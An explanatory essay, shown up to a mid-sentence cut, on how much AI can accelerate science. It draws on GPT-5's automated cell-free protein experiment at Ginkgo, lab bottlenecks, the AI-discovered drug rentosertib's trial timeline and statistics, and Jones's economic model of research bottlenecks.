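Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the mixture's cost, and GPT-5 didn't normally choose how much of them to use. The standard protocol gave every recipe the same amounts, both lower than in the baseline. With the same yield, this change alone would have reduced the cost to about $560 per gram, achieving half of the total saving. GPT-5 deserves some credit for this half if its recipes kept the yield up with less lysate. But Ginkgo's staff had also improved how they made the lysate, and the baseline yield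 came from the published paper, not from a test with Ginkgo's materials.

The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis software, more detailed results and the Jewett group's paper on the baseline recipe. Ginkgo's staff switched to the better lysate and a new DNA template at about the same time. Jewett called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

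The best evidence for GPT-5's own contribution comes from before it had seen that paper. It suggested replacing the building blocks of RNA, an expensive group of ingredients, with cheaper versions, which had also been central to the Jewett group's recipe. GPT-5 could have known the idea from older papers, but it did pick out a change that mattered. Its designs were also reliable. Only two of its 480 plates had serious flaws, including one that contained nothing but two sugars because of a unit conversion error.

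GPT-5 also had 29,527 tests, 24 times as many as the Jewett group's 1,231. If both had picked recipes at random and recipe quality followed a bell curve, the best of 1,231 would be about 3.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 29,527 about 4.1. So the extra tests could have produced a better recipe without better reasoning.

A fair comparison would give a standard statistical method, usually Bayesian optimisation, the same laboratory, materials and number of tests. In Bayesian optimisation, a program fits a statistical model to all the results so far after each round. The model predicts the yield of every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then picks recipes whose predicted yield is high, or whose prediction is uncertain enough that the real yield could be much higher.

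In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), such standard methods consistently beat language models at choosing experiments on genes and molecules. The language models did just as well when given shuffled results instead of the true ones, so they apparently relied on prior knowledge and learned nothing from the experiments. Newer language models can analyse data by writing code, but *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) found that agents choosing recipes still didn't routinely fit models to their results.

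Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, plan the right kind of comparison for their own AI system. They will test it against human experts, random search and Bayesian optimisation on the same experimental budget, and measure how many trials each needs to reach a target. For GPT-5, adding a version that receives shuffled results would also help. If that version found equally good recipes, GPT-5's gains would have come from the large number of tests, not from learning from the robots' results.

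### Waiting, throughput, price and noise

Cells and chemical reactions take time, and running more of them in parallel doesn't make any of them faster. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under good conditions, while human cells divide about once a day. Growing one cell into a thousand takes about ten doublings, which is a little over three hours for the bacterium and ten days for human cells. A hundred incubators would produce a hundred times as many human cells, but they would still take ten days.

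Researchers can sometimes shorten or avoid the wait by changing the method. One salt-marsh bacterium divides every 9.4 minutes, and cell-free synthesis removes the need to grow modified cells for each test. A better protocol doesn't always shorten the wait, though. OpenAI reported that in an earlier test, GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA in cells 79 times as efficient. This makes it easier to produce large collections of DNA, but the cells still need time to grow.

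Machine throughput, the number of tests a laboratory can run in a given time, stops being a limit if someone pays for enough robots to run the tests in parallel. With too few robots, samples wait in a queue. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20.

The price per test limits how many tests anyone can afford, and running them in parallel only means paying for them sooner. At McCarty's price of about $0.10 per letter of DNA, the gene for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300, because each amino acid takes three letters. Testing 1,000 such designs would therefore cost about $300,000 for the DNA alone. Robots don't remove this cost, and Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in automated laboratories.

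Noise is the variation between measurements of the same thing. Repeating a measurement in parallel reduces noise slowly, because averaging *n* independent measurements divides the random error by √*n*. In the first round of GPT-5's experiment, copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff changed some of the ingredient solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%. To get the same precision by repetition alone, they would have needed at least (40/17)² ≈ 5.5 times as many copies of every recipe.

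As with the A-Lab's X-ray identifications, repeating a test doesn't correct an error that every copy shares. The small wells receive less oxygen than larger tubes, which changes how well a recipe works. The recipe that was cheapest in tubes made only 0.29 grams per litre in the wells. Another made 0.78 in the wells but less than the first in tubes. A search that used only the wells could therefore have discarded the eventual winner.

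### Six experiments in a row

If a project needs six two-day experiments, and each can be designed only after the previous result is in, the project takes 6 × 2 = 12 days whether the laboratory has one robot or a thousand. More robots only let the laboratory run more such projects at the same time.

Better choice of experiments can shorten the sequence. If an AI system can work out the results of two of the six experiments from published data, the project takes eight days. The system can also guess a result and start the next experiment while the robots check the guess. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right, and the system never looks more than one experiment ahead, all six experiments take about seven days on average. A wrong guess wastes materials but no time, since the true result arrives no later than it otherwise would. But starting early doesn't work if the next experiment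 needs cells or chemicals that the previous one produces.

GPT-5's last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. In each round, the reaction took less than a day and GPT-5's analysis took about an hour, so instant analysis would have shortened a round by about 0.2%. Most of the time presumably went into preparing materials, running dozens of plates and retesting the best recipes. Better logistics could therefore have made these rounds much faster, and a model that needed two rounds instead of three would have saved about 20 days.

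### What automated laboratories can do in 2026

In most laboratories, scientists still carry samples between separate automated machines, Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told R&D World. Ginkgo's laboratory connects its machines with robotic arms and a transport track. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened a service that runs experiments for outside researchers from $39 each, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Ginkgo is also building a laboratory with 97 robots for the US Department of Energy, due to open by 2030.

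These laboratories work best when every sample goes through the same few steps. Unexpected physical problems still stop them. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient can halt work at the A-Lab overnight, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

Problems that don't trigger an alert can cause longer delays. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking out of a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction and making one project fail repeatedly. A person might notice an oily film on the liquid, but a robot will detect it only if someone has equipped it to do so.

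Connecting the machines is another obstacle, because each manufacturer has its own software. In August 2026, Anthropic released an early version of its Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. Each device gets a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "read" and "write" into the device's own language. The driver also gives an AI agent a file describing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. The standard works with AI models from any company.

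Anthropic reports that this standard cuts the time needed to connect devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran experiments on the effects of different doses about three times as fast as before. At the drug company Genentech, an agent measuring protein mistook errors caused by bubbles for a software fault. Its first response produced more foam, and experts had to step in, according to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. Devices without a programming interface can't use the standard yet.

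Agents can now run some delicate experiments for days. *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that received brief instructions for studying electrons in very thin semiconductors near absolute zero. It planned the measurements, ran them for up to six days without help and wrote a report. When one sample was poor, it skipped the remaining measurements and reported that it had found no reliable signal. A fixed program prevented it from exceeding safe voltages and temperatures. But experts still have to work with the agent to prepare and rehearse detailed instructions for every new type of device, so it mostly carries out and adapts procedures that people have designed.

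### Psychology experiments without a laboratory

Some psychology experiments need no robots because the participants answer questions in a web browser. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system that runs the whole research cycle. It writes theories as programs that predict people's answers, designs an experiment to distinguish between the theories, recruits participants through the website Prolific, and revises the theories to fit the results.

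In one task, people saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. Auto-Psych picked the pairs of sequences for which its theories' predictions differed most. Suppose two theories are equally plausible. If one predicts that 90% of people will choose the first sequence and the other predicts 10%, one answer provides about 0.53 bits of information about which is right. If they predict 60% and 40%, it provides only 0.03 bits, so a well-chosen question can provide about 18 times as much information as a poor one.

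Auto-Psych ran nine experiments on this task, with 359 participants and 23,104 answers. It started from four theories based on published research, and each of its three independent runs found a theory that predicted people's choices much better than those four. It also beat the published theories on two other tasks, one of which used answers other researchers had already collected.

A theory that predicts better isn't always easier to understand. The best coin-flip theory had 17 general parameters and six more for each participant, while the most complex published one had seven in total. Prystawski and colleagues removed parts of the new theories and found that much of this complexity was necessary to predict the answers well. Automation also didn't prevent ordinary mistakes. A software bug made one run drop six of the eight theories it should have carried over to its second experiment.

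Online psychology experiments largely avoid the four limits on laboratory experiments. Hundreds of people can take part at once, each needs only a short time, and no one has to prepare samples. Their answers are noisy, but researchers can easily recruit more participants. This works for quick judgements, such as those about coin flips, but running a study online wouldn't shorten it if it had to track how children's memory develops over five years.

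## Clinical trials as the limit: the drug rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) slowly fills the lungs with scar tissue, and about half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. The standard drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the damage but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, started looking for a better one in 2019. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken its drug rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, which is usually the last test before approval. If all goes well, the company expects approval in September 2030.

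### Choosing the target and the molecule

A drug's target is the molecule it acts on, usually a protein. Insilico's PandaOmics software ranked possible targets using gene activity in scarred lungs, maps of how genes interact, and the text of papers, grants and trial records. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe checking the method by training it only on data from before a certain date, then testing whether it could predict which targets drug companies took up later. For IPF, they limited the search to kinases, a class of proteins that drugs can often block, and filtered for novelty, which left a kinase called TNIK ranked first.

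TNIK was new as a target for IPF, but cancer researchers had studied it for years. An earlier study had found that a drug blocking TNIK reduced a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells.

Another program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape other researchers had measured with X-rays. The first molecules that bound tightly to TNIK also dissolved poorly and broke down too fast in liver tests, so the team made and tested improved versions. Insilico Medicine (2026) said in a July announcement that it typically makes 60 to 200 molecules per project.

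Ren and colleagues then gave the drug to mice with chemically scarred lungs. After two weeks, the higher doses had cut the scarred area by more than 75% compared with untreated mice. Nintedanib did about as well in the same experiment, yet in people it only slows the disease. These mice are therefore a poor guide to whether a drug can reverse scarring in patients.

Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) reports that the work up to this point took just under 18 months and cost about $2.6 million.

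### Eleven years from start to approval

Before the main trials, eight healthy volunteers took a tiny dose so that researchers could see how the drug moves through the body. Phase 1 tests whether a drug is safe and how much people can tolerate. Ren and colleagues' phase 1 trial enrolled 78 healthy volunteers, who took single doses of up to 120 mg or daily doses for a week. Phase 2 gives the drug to a limited number of patients to find side effects, the right dose and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 is meant to produce enough evidence for regulators to decide whether to approve the drug. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will compare it with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks.

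AI did much less in these later stages. Insilico used a program called inClinico to predict trial results and improve trial design, but Proffitt called the Phase 3 trial "surprisingly traditional" in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a company has chosen its candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

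The table combines the company's published dates with the schedule that Proffitt reported. The starting month is approximate.

| Period | Stage | Months |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 to February 2021 | Target, molecule, first tests in cells and mice | 18 |
| February 2021 to February 2022 | More animal tests and the tiny-dose study | 12 |
| February 2022 to June 2023 | Phase 1 and preparation for Phase 2a | 16 |
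| June 2023 to August 2024 | Phase 2a | 14 |
| August 2024 to September 2026 | Preparation for Phase 3 | 25 |
| September 2026 to December 2029 | Phase 3 (planned) | 39 |
| December 2029 to September 2030 | Application and review (planned) | 9 |
| | Total | 133 |

If the whole first stage had taken no time, the drug would arrive 18 months sooner, in March 2029, and the project would be 14% shorter, a speed-up of 1.16. But that stage includes making molecules and testing them on cells and mice. If computation took half of the stage, instant computation would save nine months, or 7% of the project.

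AI had already saved more time than that. Insilico's July announcement puts the conventional time for the first stage at 2.5 to 4 years, and Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts it at 4.5 years. On those figures, a conventional project would have taken about 12 to 14 years instead of 11.

The 25 months between Phase 2a and Phase 3 were longer than the whole first stage. During that time Insilico analysed and published its results, talked to regulators and raised $293 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong (pharmaphorum, *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO*). The company skipped a larger Phase 2b trial, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Running one would have made the gap longer. The schedule covers only China. Insilico has made its US application for trials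 of the oral drug inactive, so American patients will probably wait longer.

### What 71 patients can show

The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 hospitals in China. Researchers randomly assigned 17 of them to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses of rentosertib: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and about half of the patients also took nintedanib or pirfenidone.

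The trial's main goal was to test safety. Side effects occurred at similar rates in all four groups, and serious ones were rare. Drug Discovery and Development reported that patients who stopped treatment did so mostly because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, the research team's own account, gives these results:

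- Patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98 ml on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 186 ml.
- Patients on placebo lost 20 ml on average, with an interval from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml.

The first interval excludes zero, so the group on the highest single dose probably did improve. That isn't the same as doing better than placebo. The difference between the groups is 119 ml. The two intervals imply standard errors of about 42 and 45 ml, so the standard error of the difference is

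√(42² + 45²) ≈ 62 ml.

This gives a 95% interval for the drug's effect of slightly below zero to about 240 ml. The most likely effect is large, since *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 ml. But the trial is also compatible with no effect. Another 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, calls the gain statistically significant "versus placebo", which seems to confuse the two comparisons.

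In groups this small, one bad measurement matters. Before treatment, two patients, one of them on placebo, each had readings that differed by more than 600 ml between two visits. A 600 ml error in one patient moves the average of a group of 17 by about 35 ml.

Insilico describes the benefit as dose-dependent, but patients on 30 mg twice a day improved less than those on 60 mg once a day, who took the same daily amount. Perhaps a high peak level in the blood matters, or perhaps the best group's result was partly luck. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) also reports an odd pattern, in a much larger Phase 3 trial of another IPF drug, admilparant, with about 1,255 patients. The 60 mg dose significantly beat placebo, but the 120 mg dose did not.

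In its interim report, Insilico calls the Phase 2a data "definitive clinical evidence" for its approach. Xu Zuojun, who led the trial, was more careful in the company's announcement of the results, saying that the groups were fairly small and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings. If half of the Phase 3 patients take a placebo, each group will be about nine times as large as in Phase 2a. If results also vary as much between patients as they did then, each group's average will be about three times as precise.

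### Better choices instead of faster ones

Rentosertib has not failed so far, but most drugs that enter trials do. If AI can pick candidates that are more likely to work, it can produce more drugs without shortening any trial. This gives optimists a good reply to the argument that trials will hold AI back.

The usual figures for drug failures come from the biotechnology trade group BIO and its partners, who studied trials from 2011 to 2020. The table applies these figures to 1,000 candidates, then doubles the success rate in Phase 2, the phase candidates are least likely to pass.

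| Step | Success rate | Candidates left out of 1,000 | With the Phase 2 rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 520 | 520 |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 150 | 301 |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 87 | 174 |
| Approval | 90.6% | 79 | 157 |

Doubling the Phase 2 success rate doubles the number of approved drugs. Saving 18 months on every project makes drugs available sooner but doesn't change the share that succeed. Faster discovery raises the number of drugs approved each year only if companies pay to put more candidates into trials.

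The doubling assumes that the extra drugs succeed in Phase 3 as often as the others. If a company gets more drugs through Phase 2 by running small trials and trusting lucky results, the extra drugs will fail later, at greater expense.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes a different objection, reported by the AI news outlet Transformer. She argues that improving the odds that a drug works doesn't make it quicker to prove that it works. This is true for a drug with a given effect, but a drug that works much better can be tested in fewer patients. The number needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many. For rentosertib, that would mean 80 patients instead of 320, cutting enrolment from 26 months to less than seven at the planned pace.

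Regulators might still want the larger trial to look for side effects. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. With 160 patients on the drug, that is about 2%. With 40, it is 7.5%, which is high for a side effect as serious as liver failure.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The most cited evidence that AI picks better candidates is a 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues, which covers trials up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase 1, 21 (88%) succeeded. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded. If these rates held and later steps succeeded at the usual rates, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs entering trials would be approved, compared with 8% for the industry.

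The Phase 1 result is encouraging because even the lower end of its 95% interval, 68%, is above the industry average. This makes sense, since Phase 1 success depends largely on chemical properties, such as how quickly the liver breaks a drug down, and software can now predict those quite well.

Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which is harder to predict, even with AlphaFold's protein structures. With only ten drugs, the 95% interval for the Phase 2 success rate runs from 12% to 74%. If AI-discovered drugs were no better than average, four or more successes in ten would still happen about a third of the time.

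The drugs in such a count are also not a random sample. There is no agreed definition of "AI-discovered", and companies have a reason to use the label for drugs that are doing well. Many of these drugs act on targets that other companies had already tested in people, which makes them more likely to succeed regardless of who designed them. Small companies may move a drug into the next phase because their survival depends on it, and that move can be counted as a success.

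Later results were mixed. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which pharmaphorum describes as AI-designed, succeeded in Phase 3. Regulators had already approved another drug with the same target in 2022, so the trial supports using computers to design molecules more than using them to choose targets. In 2025, the AI drug company Recursion dropped REC-994, a treatment for abnormal blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm promising signs from a Phase 2 trial of 62 patients.

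Rentosertib is a better test than most because software proposed both the target and the molecule. Still, it's only one drug, and the average drug at this stage has a 58% chance of passing Phase 3.

### Could trials be shorter?

Patients have to take rentosertib for 12 weeks in Phase 2a and 52 weeks in Phase 3. Together that is about 15 months, or 11% of the 133-month timeline. Most of the rest goes into finding patients, preparing the next trial, earlier testing and paperwork, so there is room to shorten the timeline even if the disease can't be sped up.

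**Recruitment.** The company expects to take 26 months to enrol 320 patients at about 50 hospitals, or one patient per hospital every four months. In Phase 2a, hospitals enrolled patients about 45% faster. At that pace, Phase 3 enrolment would take 18 months. If every patient could start on the first day, the results would arrive 26 months sooner, which would save more time than removing the entire first stage of the project.

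AI can help find eligible patients in medical records. In a randomised trial that Unlu and colleagues published in 2025, a language model screened records for a study of heart failure, and nearly twice as many patients enrolled as with manual screening. But better screening can't increase the number of patients available for IPF trials. The disease is uncommon, several companies are testing drugs for it, and some patients won't risk being given a placebo for a year.

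**Earlier markers of benefit.** A marker is a measurement that changes before the outcome patients care about. IPF trials already use lung capacity as a marker, so they can finish without waiting to see who dies. A measurement at three months instead of twelve would save another nine months. Some evidence supports this. In 2022, Khan and colleagues pooled data from IPF trials and found that patients who lost more lung capacity in the first three months were more likely to die later.

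Blood tests might give an answer even sooner. In the rentosertib trial, levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in scarring, fell most in patients whose lungs improved. But a marker can improve while patients get worse. In a trial around 1990, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, yet more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

The only way to find out whether a marker can be trusted is to compare it with patients' eventual outcomes in many trials. AI could help with the analysis, but, as Transformer points out, the data have to come from trials that run at today's speed.

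**Simulated control groups.** A model trained on past patients can predict how each person in a trial would have done on placebo. Researchers then compare the actual result with the prediction, which removes some of the variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the real outcomes, the trial needs only

1 − ρ²

times as many patients. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number by 25%, which would save rentosertib's Phase 3 trial about six months of enrolment. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022 for trials that still have a real control group.

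Dropping the real control group would save more time but would be much riskier. Placebo patients in the large nintedanib trials published in 2014 lost more than 200 ml of lung capacity a year, or about 50 ml every 12 weeks. The placebo group in the rentosertib trial lost only 20 ml over 12 weeks, perhaps by chance or because many of them were taking other IPF drugs. Comparing rentosertib with the nintedanib trials' placebo patients instead would have made its benefit look about 30 ml larger.

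**Regulatory change.** Amodei has called for faster approval of promising drugs because he expects AI to produce many that work very well. For rentosertib, the planned application and review take nine months, so even instant approval after Phase 3 would save less time than recruiting patients quickly. Approving it on the Phase 2a results would have saved about five years, but those results are compatible with the drug having no effect.

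Regulators already approve some cancer drugs on early markers, on condition that companies run further trials. In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff looked at 46 such US approvals, each with more than five years of follow-up. Later trials had shown that the drug helped patients live longer or better in only 43% of cases. The others may include useful drugs that companies never tested properly, but many patients took drugs without anyone knowing whether they worked.

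Teslo wants more and faster early trials in people, which would give companies better information before they commit to Phase 3. Companies could also prepare for one phase while the previous one is still running. Insilico would have wasted the money spent on preparation if Phase 2a had failed, but it could have avoided much of the 25-month gap.

The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast trials can be when money is no obstacle. Pfizer and BioNTech overlapped their trial phases, and their main trial, which began in July 2020, showed in less than four months that the vaccine worked. They also had advantages that an IPF drug lacks: tens of thousands of volunteers, a fast-spreading disease and a vaccine that prevented about 95% of cases.

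With a slow disease, researchers can learn some things only by waiting. IPF patients might take rentosertib for the rest of their lives, and a 12-week trial can't show whether the benefit lasts a year or whether liver damage appears after nine months.

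## How much faster a field can go when intelligence is cheap

OpenAI's agents solved a famous mathematical problem in under four days, but removing the entire first stage of the rentosertib project would have shortened it by only 14%. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, presents a formal model that can explain such differences. Jones started from Amodei's question of how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. In his model, the answer for any field depends on the share of research tasks machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

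### Research as an average of many tasks

Jones divides research into a large number of tasks, such as reading papers, writing code, growing cells and analysing results. The rate of progress is

d*Z*/d*t* = ζ × *Z*^φ × [∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

- *Z* is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the speed of a program or the survival of patients with some disease, and d*Z*/d*t* is how fast it improves.
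- *r*(*j*) is the output of task *j*. The tasks have numbers from 0 to 1, and the integral runs over all of them.
- θ is the bottleneck parameter. The lower it is, the more a slow task holds back the others.
- φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If it is positive, each advance makes the next one easier, and if it is negative, harder.
- ζ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

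People can do every task, and machines can do a share γ of them, called the automation share. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A task's output is the amount of labour or machinery used multiplied by its productivity, which is *H* for people and *m*(*j*) for a machine doing task *j*. The research team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

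The expression in square brackets, with its exponent, is a kind of average. Suppose there are two tasks, each with an output of 1, and one becomes a million times as productive. At θ = 1, the expression is the ordinary average, which rises to about 500,000. At θ = 0, it is the geometric mean, which rises to 1,000 and can grow without limit, as can the product of four stages that Agrawal and colleagues proposed. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, the average behind Amdahl's law, which stays below 2 however productive that one task becomes.

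### What unlimited intelligence would buy

Let *u* be the share of the present research budget that goes to tasks AI can't improve. If machines became infinitely good at everything else, Jones's formulas would all reduce to

highest possible speed-up = (1/*u*)^(1 + 1/|θ|),

which is 1/*u*² when θ = −1.

In official statistics, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and machines and other costs account for the other third. If all the existing machine tasks became infinitely productive, *u* would be 2/3 and research would go 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, *u* is 5/6 and the speed-up is 1.44.

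Larger gains require machines to take over work that people do now. The table compares the results for θ = −1 with those from Amdahl's law for the same shares.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | *u* | Amdahl's law, 1/*u* | Jones's model, 1/*u*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of existing machine tasks | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All existing machine tasks | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
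| Those and 53% of human tasks | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 0.07 | 15 | 225 |

Jones's numbers are the squares of Amdahl's because the team can move its money to other tasks. When tasks that took a third of the budget become free, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. If the team spends the savings on the remaining tasks, each gets 1.5 times as much labour, which raises the speed-up to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In the last row, each remaining human task gets 15 times as much labour, mostly from people whose old tasks are now done by machines.

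For simplicity, Jones assumes that researchers are equally productive at every task, so in the model a programmer replaced by AI can immediately start running clinical trials. If people and money can't move between tasks at all, the Amdahl column applies, and a tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over 85% of human tasks instead of 53%. Real fields will probably start near the Amdahl column and move towards the other column as people retrain.

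Besides the limiting case of infinitely good machines, Jones works out combinations of automation and ability that would speed up progress tenfold, assuming that machines do half of all tasks today. If machines took over 60% of the tasks people still do, they would need to become about 100 times as productive. If they took over 80%, about 10 times would be enough. But if they took over every human task without becoming any better on average than they are now, progress would speed up only 2.25 times, because automating a task adds nothing when the machine costs as much as a person.

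This gives a rough test of Amodei's forecast that powerful AI would speed up biology tenfold. At θ = −1, even millions of genius-level AIs in a data centre couldn't achieve that speed-up if more than half of biologists' tasks had to be done outside a computer. Amodei's powerful AI could direct laboratory equipment, so how much laboratory work robots can take over matters more than how clever the AI is.

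### Mathematics, materials and drugs

Nobody has measured *u* for particular fields. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that AI could take on 90% of what limits pure mathematics but only 30% of what limits commercial aviation, where someone still has to build prototypes, run physical tests and convince regulators. Under Amdahl's law, those shares would give speed-ups of 10 times and 1.4 times.

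The table uses his figure for mathematics, 50% for materials and 20% for drug development, all of which are illustrative. The results are upper limits for infinitely capable AI, and they assume that money and people can be reallocated.

| Field | Share of spending AI could take over | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Materials | 50% | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
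| Drug development | 20% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

In mathematics, the ceiling depends heavily on the small share of the work that AI can't do. If AI could take on 95% of the work instead of 90%, the ceiling at θ = −1 would rise from 100 to 400. The ceiling also depends on whether mathematicians want to understand the proofs. If they do, and reading and digesting them takes 30% of the effort, it falls to 11. The unexplained proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis suggests that proving and understanding already proceed at very different speeds.

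For materials, the ceiling depends heavily on the assumed cost of making and testing samples with robots. Suppose robots took over half of the work that AI can't do by computation. The ceiling would rise from 4 to 16 if they did it for nothing, to about 7 if they did it for a quarter of the present cost, and not at all if they cost as much as people. The A-Lab shows that robots can do the work, but not that they can do it at these lower costs.

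For drugs, the value of θ hardly matters, because most of the money goes into trials regardless. The result depends much more on the assumption that each approved drug requires a fixed amount of testing. If AI picked better candidates and halved the number of trials per approved drug, the ceiling at θ = −1 would rise from 1.6 to 3.1. Increasing AI's share of the work from 20% to 30% would raise it only to 2.0.

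The model also measures progress per year and per dollar, not how long any one result takes. A 1.6-fold speed-up in drug development could therefore mean 60% more new drugs each year, with each taking almost as long to develop as before.

### Where the value of θ comes from

Jones takes his main estimate of θ from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields by comparing teams with different members. θ seemed to be negative in every field, which means that a weak member holds a team back more than a strong member lifts it. In the median field, θ was about −1.

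Jones points out that the study varied the people in a team and not the machines, but he argues that the same principles apply. That is a big step, because a value based on teams of people measures how well one researcher can make up for another's weaknesses, which is different from how well analysis can make up for a shortage of experiments. Human researchers also differ from each other far less than a future AI might differ from them.

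He supports the estimate with examples from history. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes improved enormously on human eyesight, but they also had a limited effect on overall progress.

These examples show that bottlenecks exist, but they are poor evidence of how strong they are. If a task that takes 1% of the budget becomes free, the model gives a speed-up of about 2% at θ = −1 and about 6% at θ = −0.2, which would be very hard to tell apart. A good test needs a task that used to take much of the budget. Jones suggests experiments in which researchers vary the resources for particular tasks and measure how the final result changes. These experiments could also show whether θ changes when the difference between tasks becomes very large.

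### Thinking that replaces experiments

Neither Amdahl's law nor a fixed list of tasks accounts for the chance that a better researcher will need fewer experiments or find a cheaper kind. Amodei expects intelligence to get around most limits eventually. In an online discussion of his essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader thought even this was too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that most of the limits are unavoidable when people could devote many times more intellectual labour to finding ways around them than civilisation has devoted to any topic.

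In the earlier cases, Ginkgo replaced living cells with cell extracts, and researchers used organoids for the first tests of fibrosis drugs. Many such substitutions together could raise a field's speed well above Jones's ceiling, because each one makes a bottleneck task cheaper.

AlphaFold is probably the best test so far, and its result is less encouraging, since the number of structures determined by experiment has kept growing. Biologists may still have skipped some experiments and done more valuable ones instead. But we shouldn't assume that a tool that could replace an experiment will reduce the time and money a field spends on experiments.

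The economist replies that getting around one bottleneck often leads to another. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed in a discussion of his paper that computers transformed central tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the work. New tools can create new tasks for people, such as deciding which of many more results to pursue.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) makes a related criticism of a similar model of the whole economy. In that model, new ideas raise productivity across tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would aim their research at the slowest tasks, because improving those would bring the largest rewards. Coey also points out that people often use AI as a partner, not a replacement. If AI makes a technician better at a bottleneck task, progress speeds up without AI taking over the task.

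We can use Jones's formulas to calculate the result of any such change by entering a higher productivity for the slow task, but not to predict how soon the change will happen. His ceilings are a reasonable starting point for the first few years after a jump in AI's abilities, but they are much less informative over several decades.

### Can thinking replace compute in AI research?

Researchers have argued most about this kind of substitution in AI research itself, where the experiments are training runs whose main expense is compute. The practical question is whether AI could improve AI software faster and faster without more chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion.

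Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a simpler formula with two inputs:

pace of progress = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

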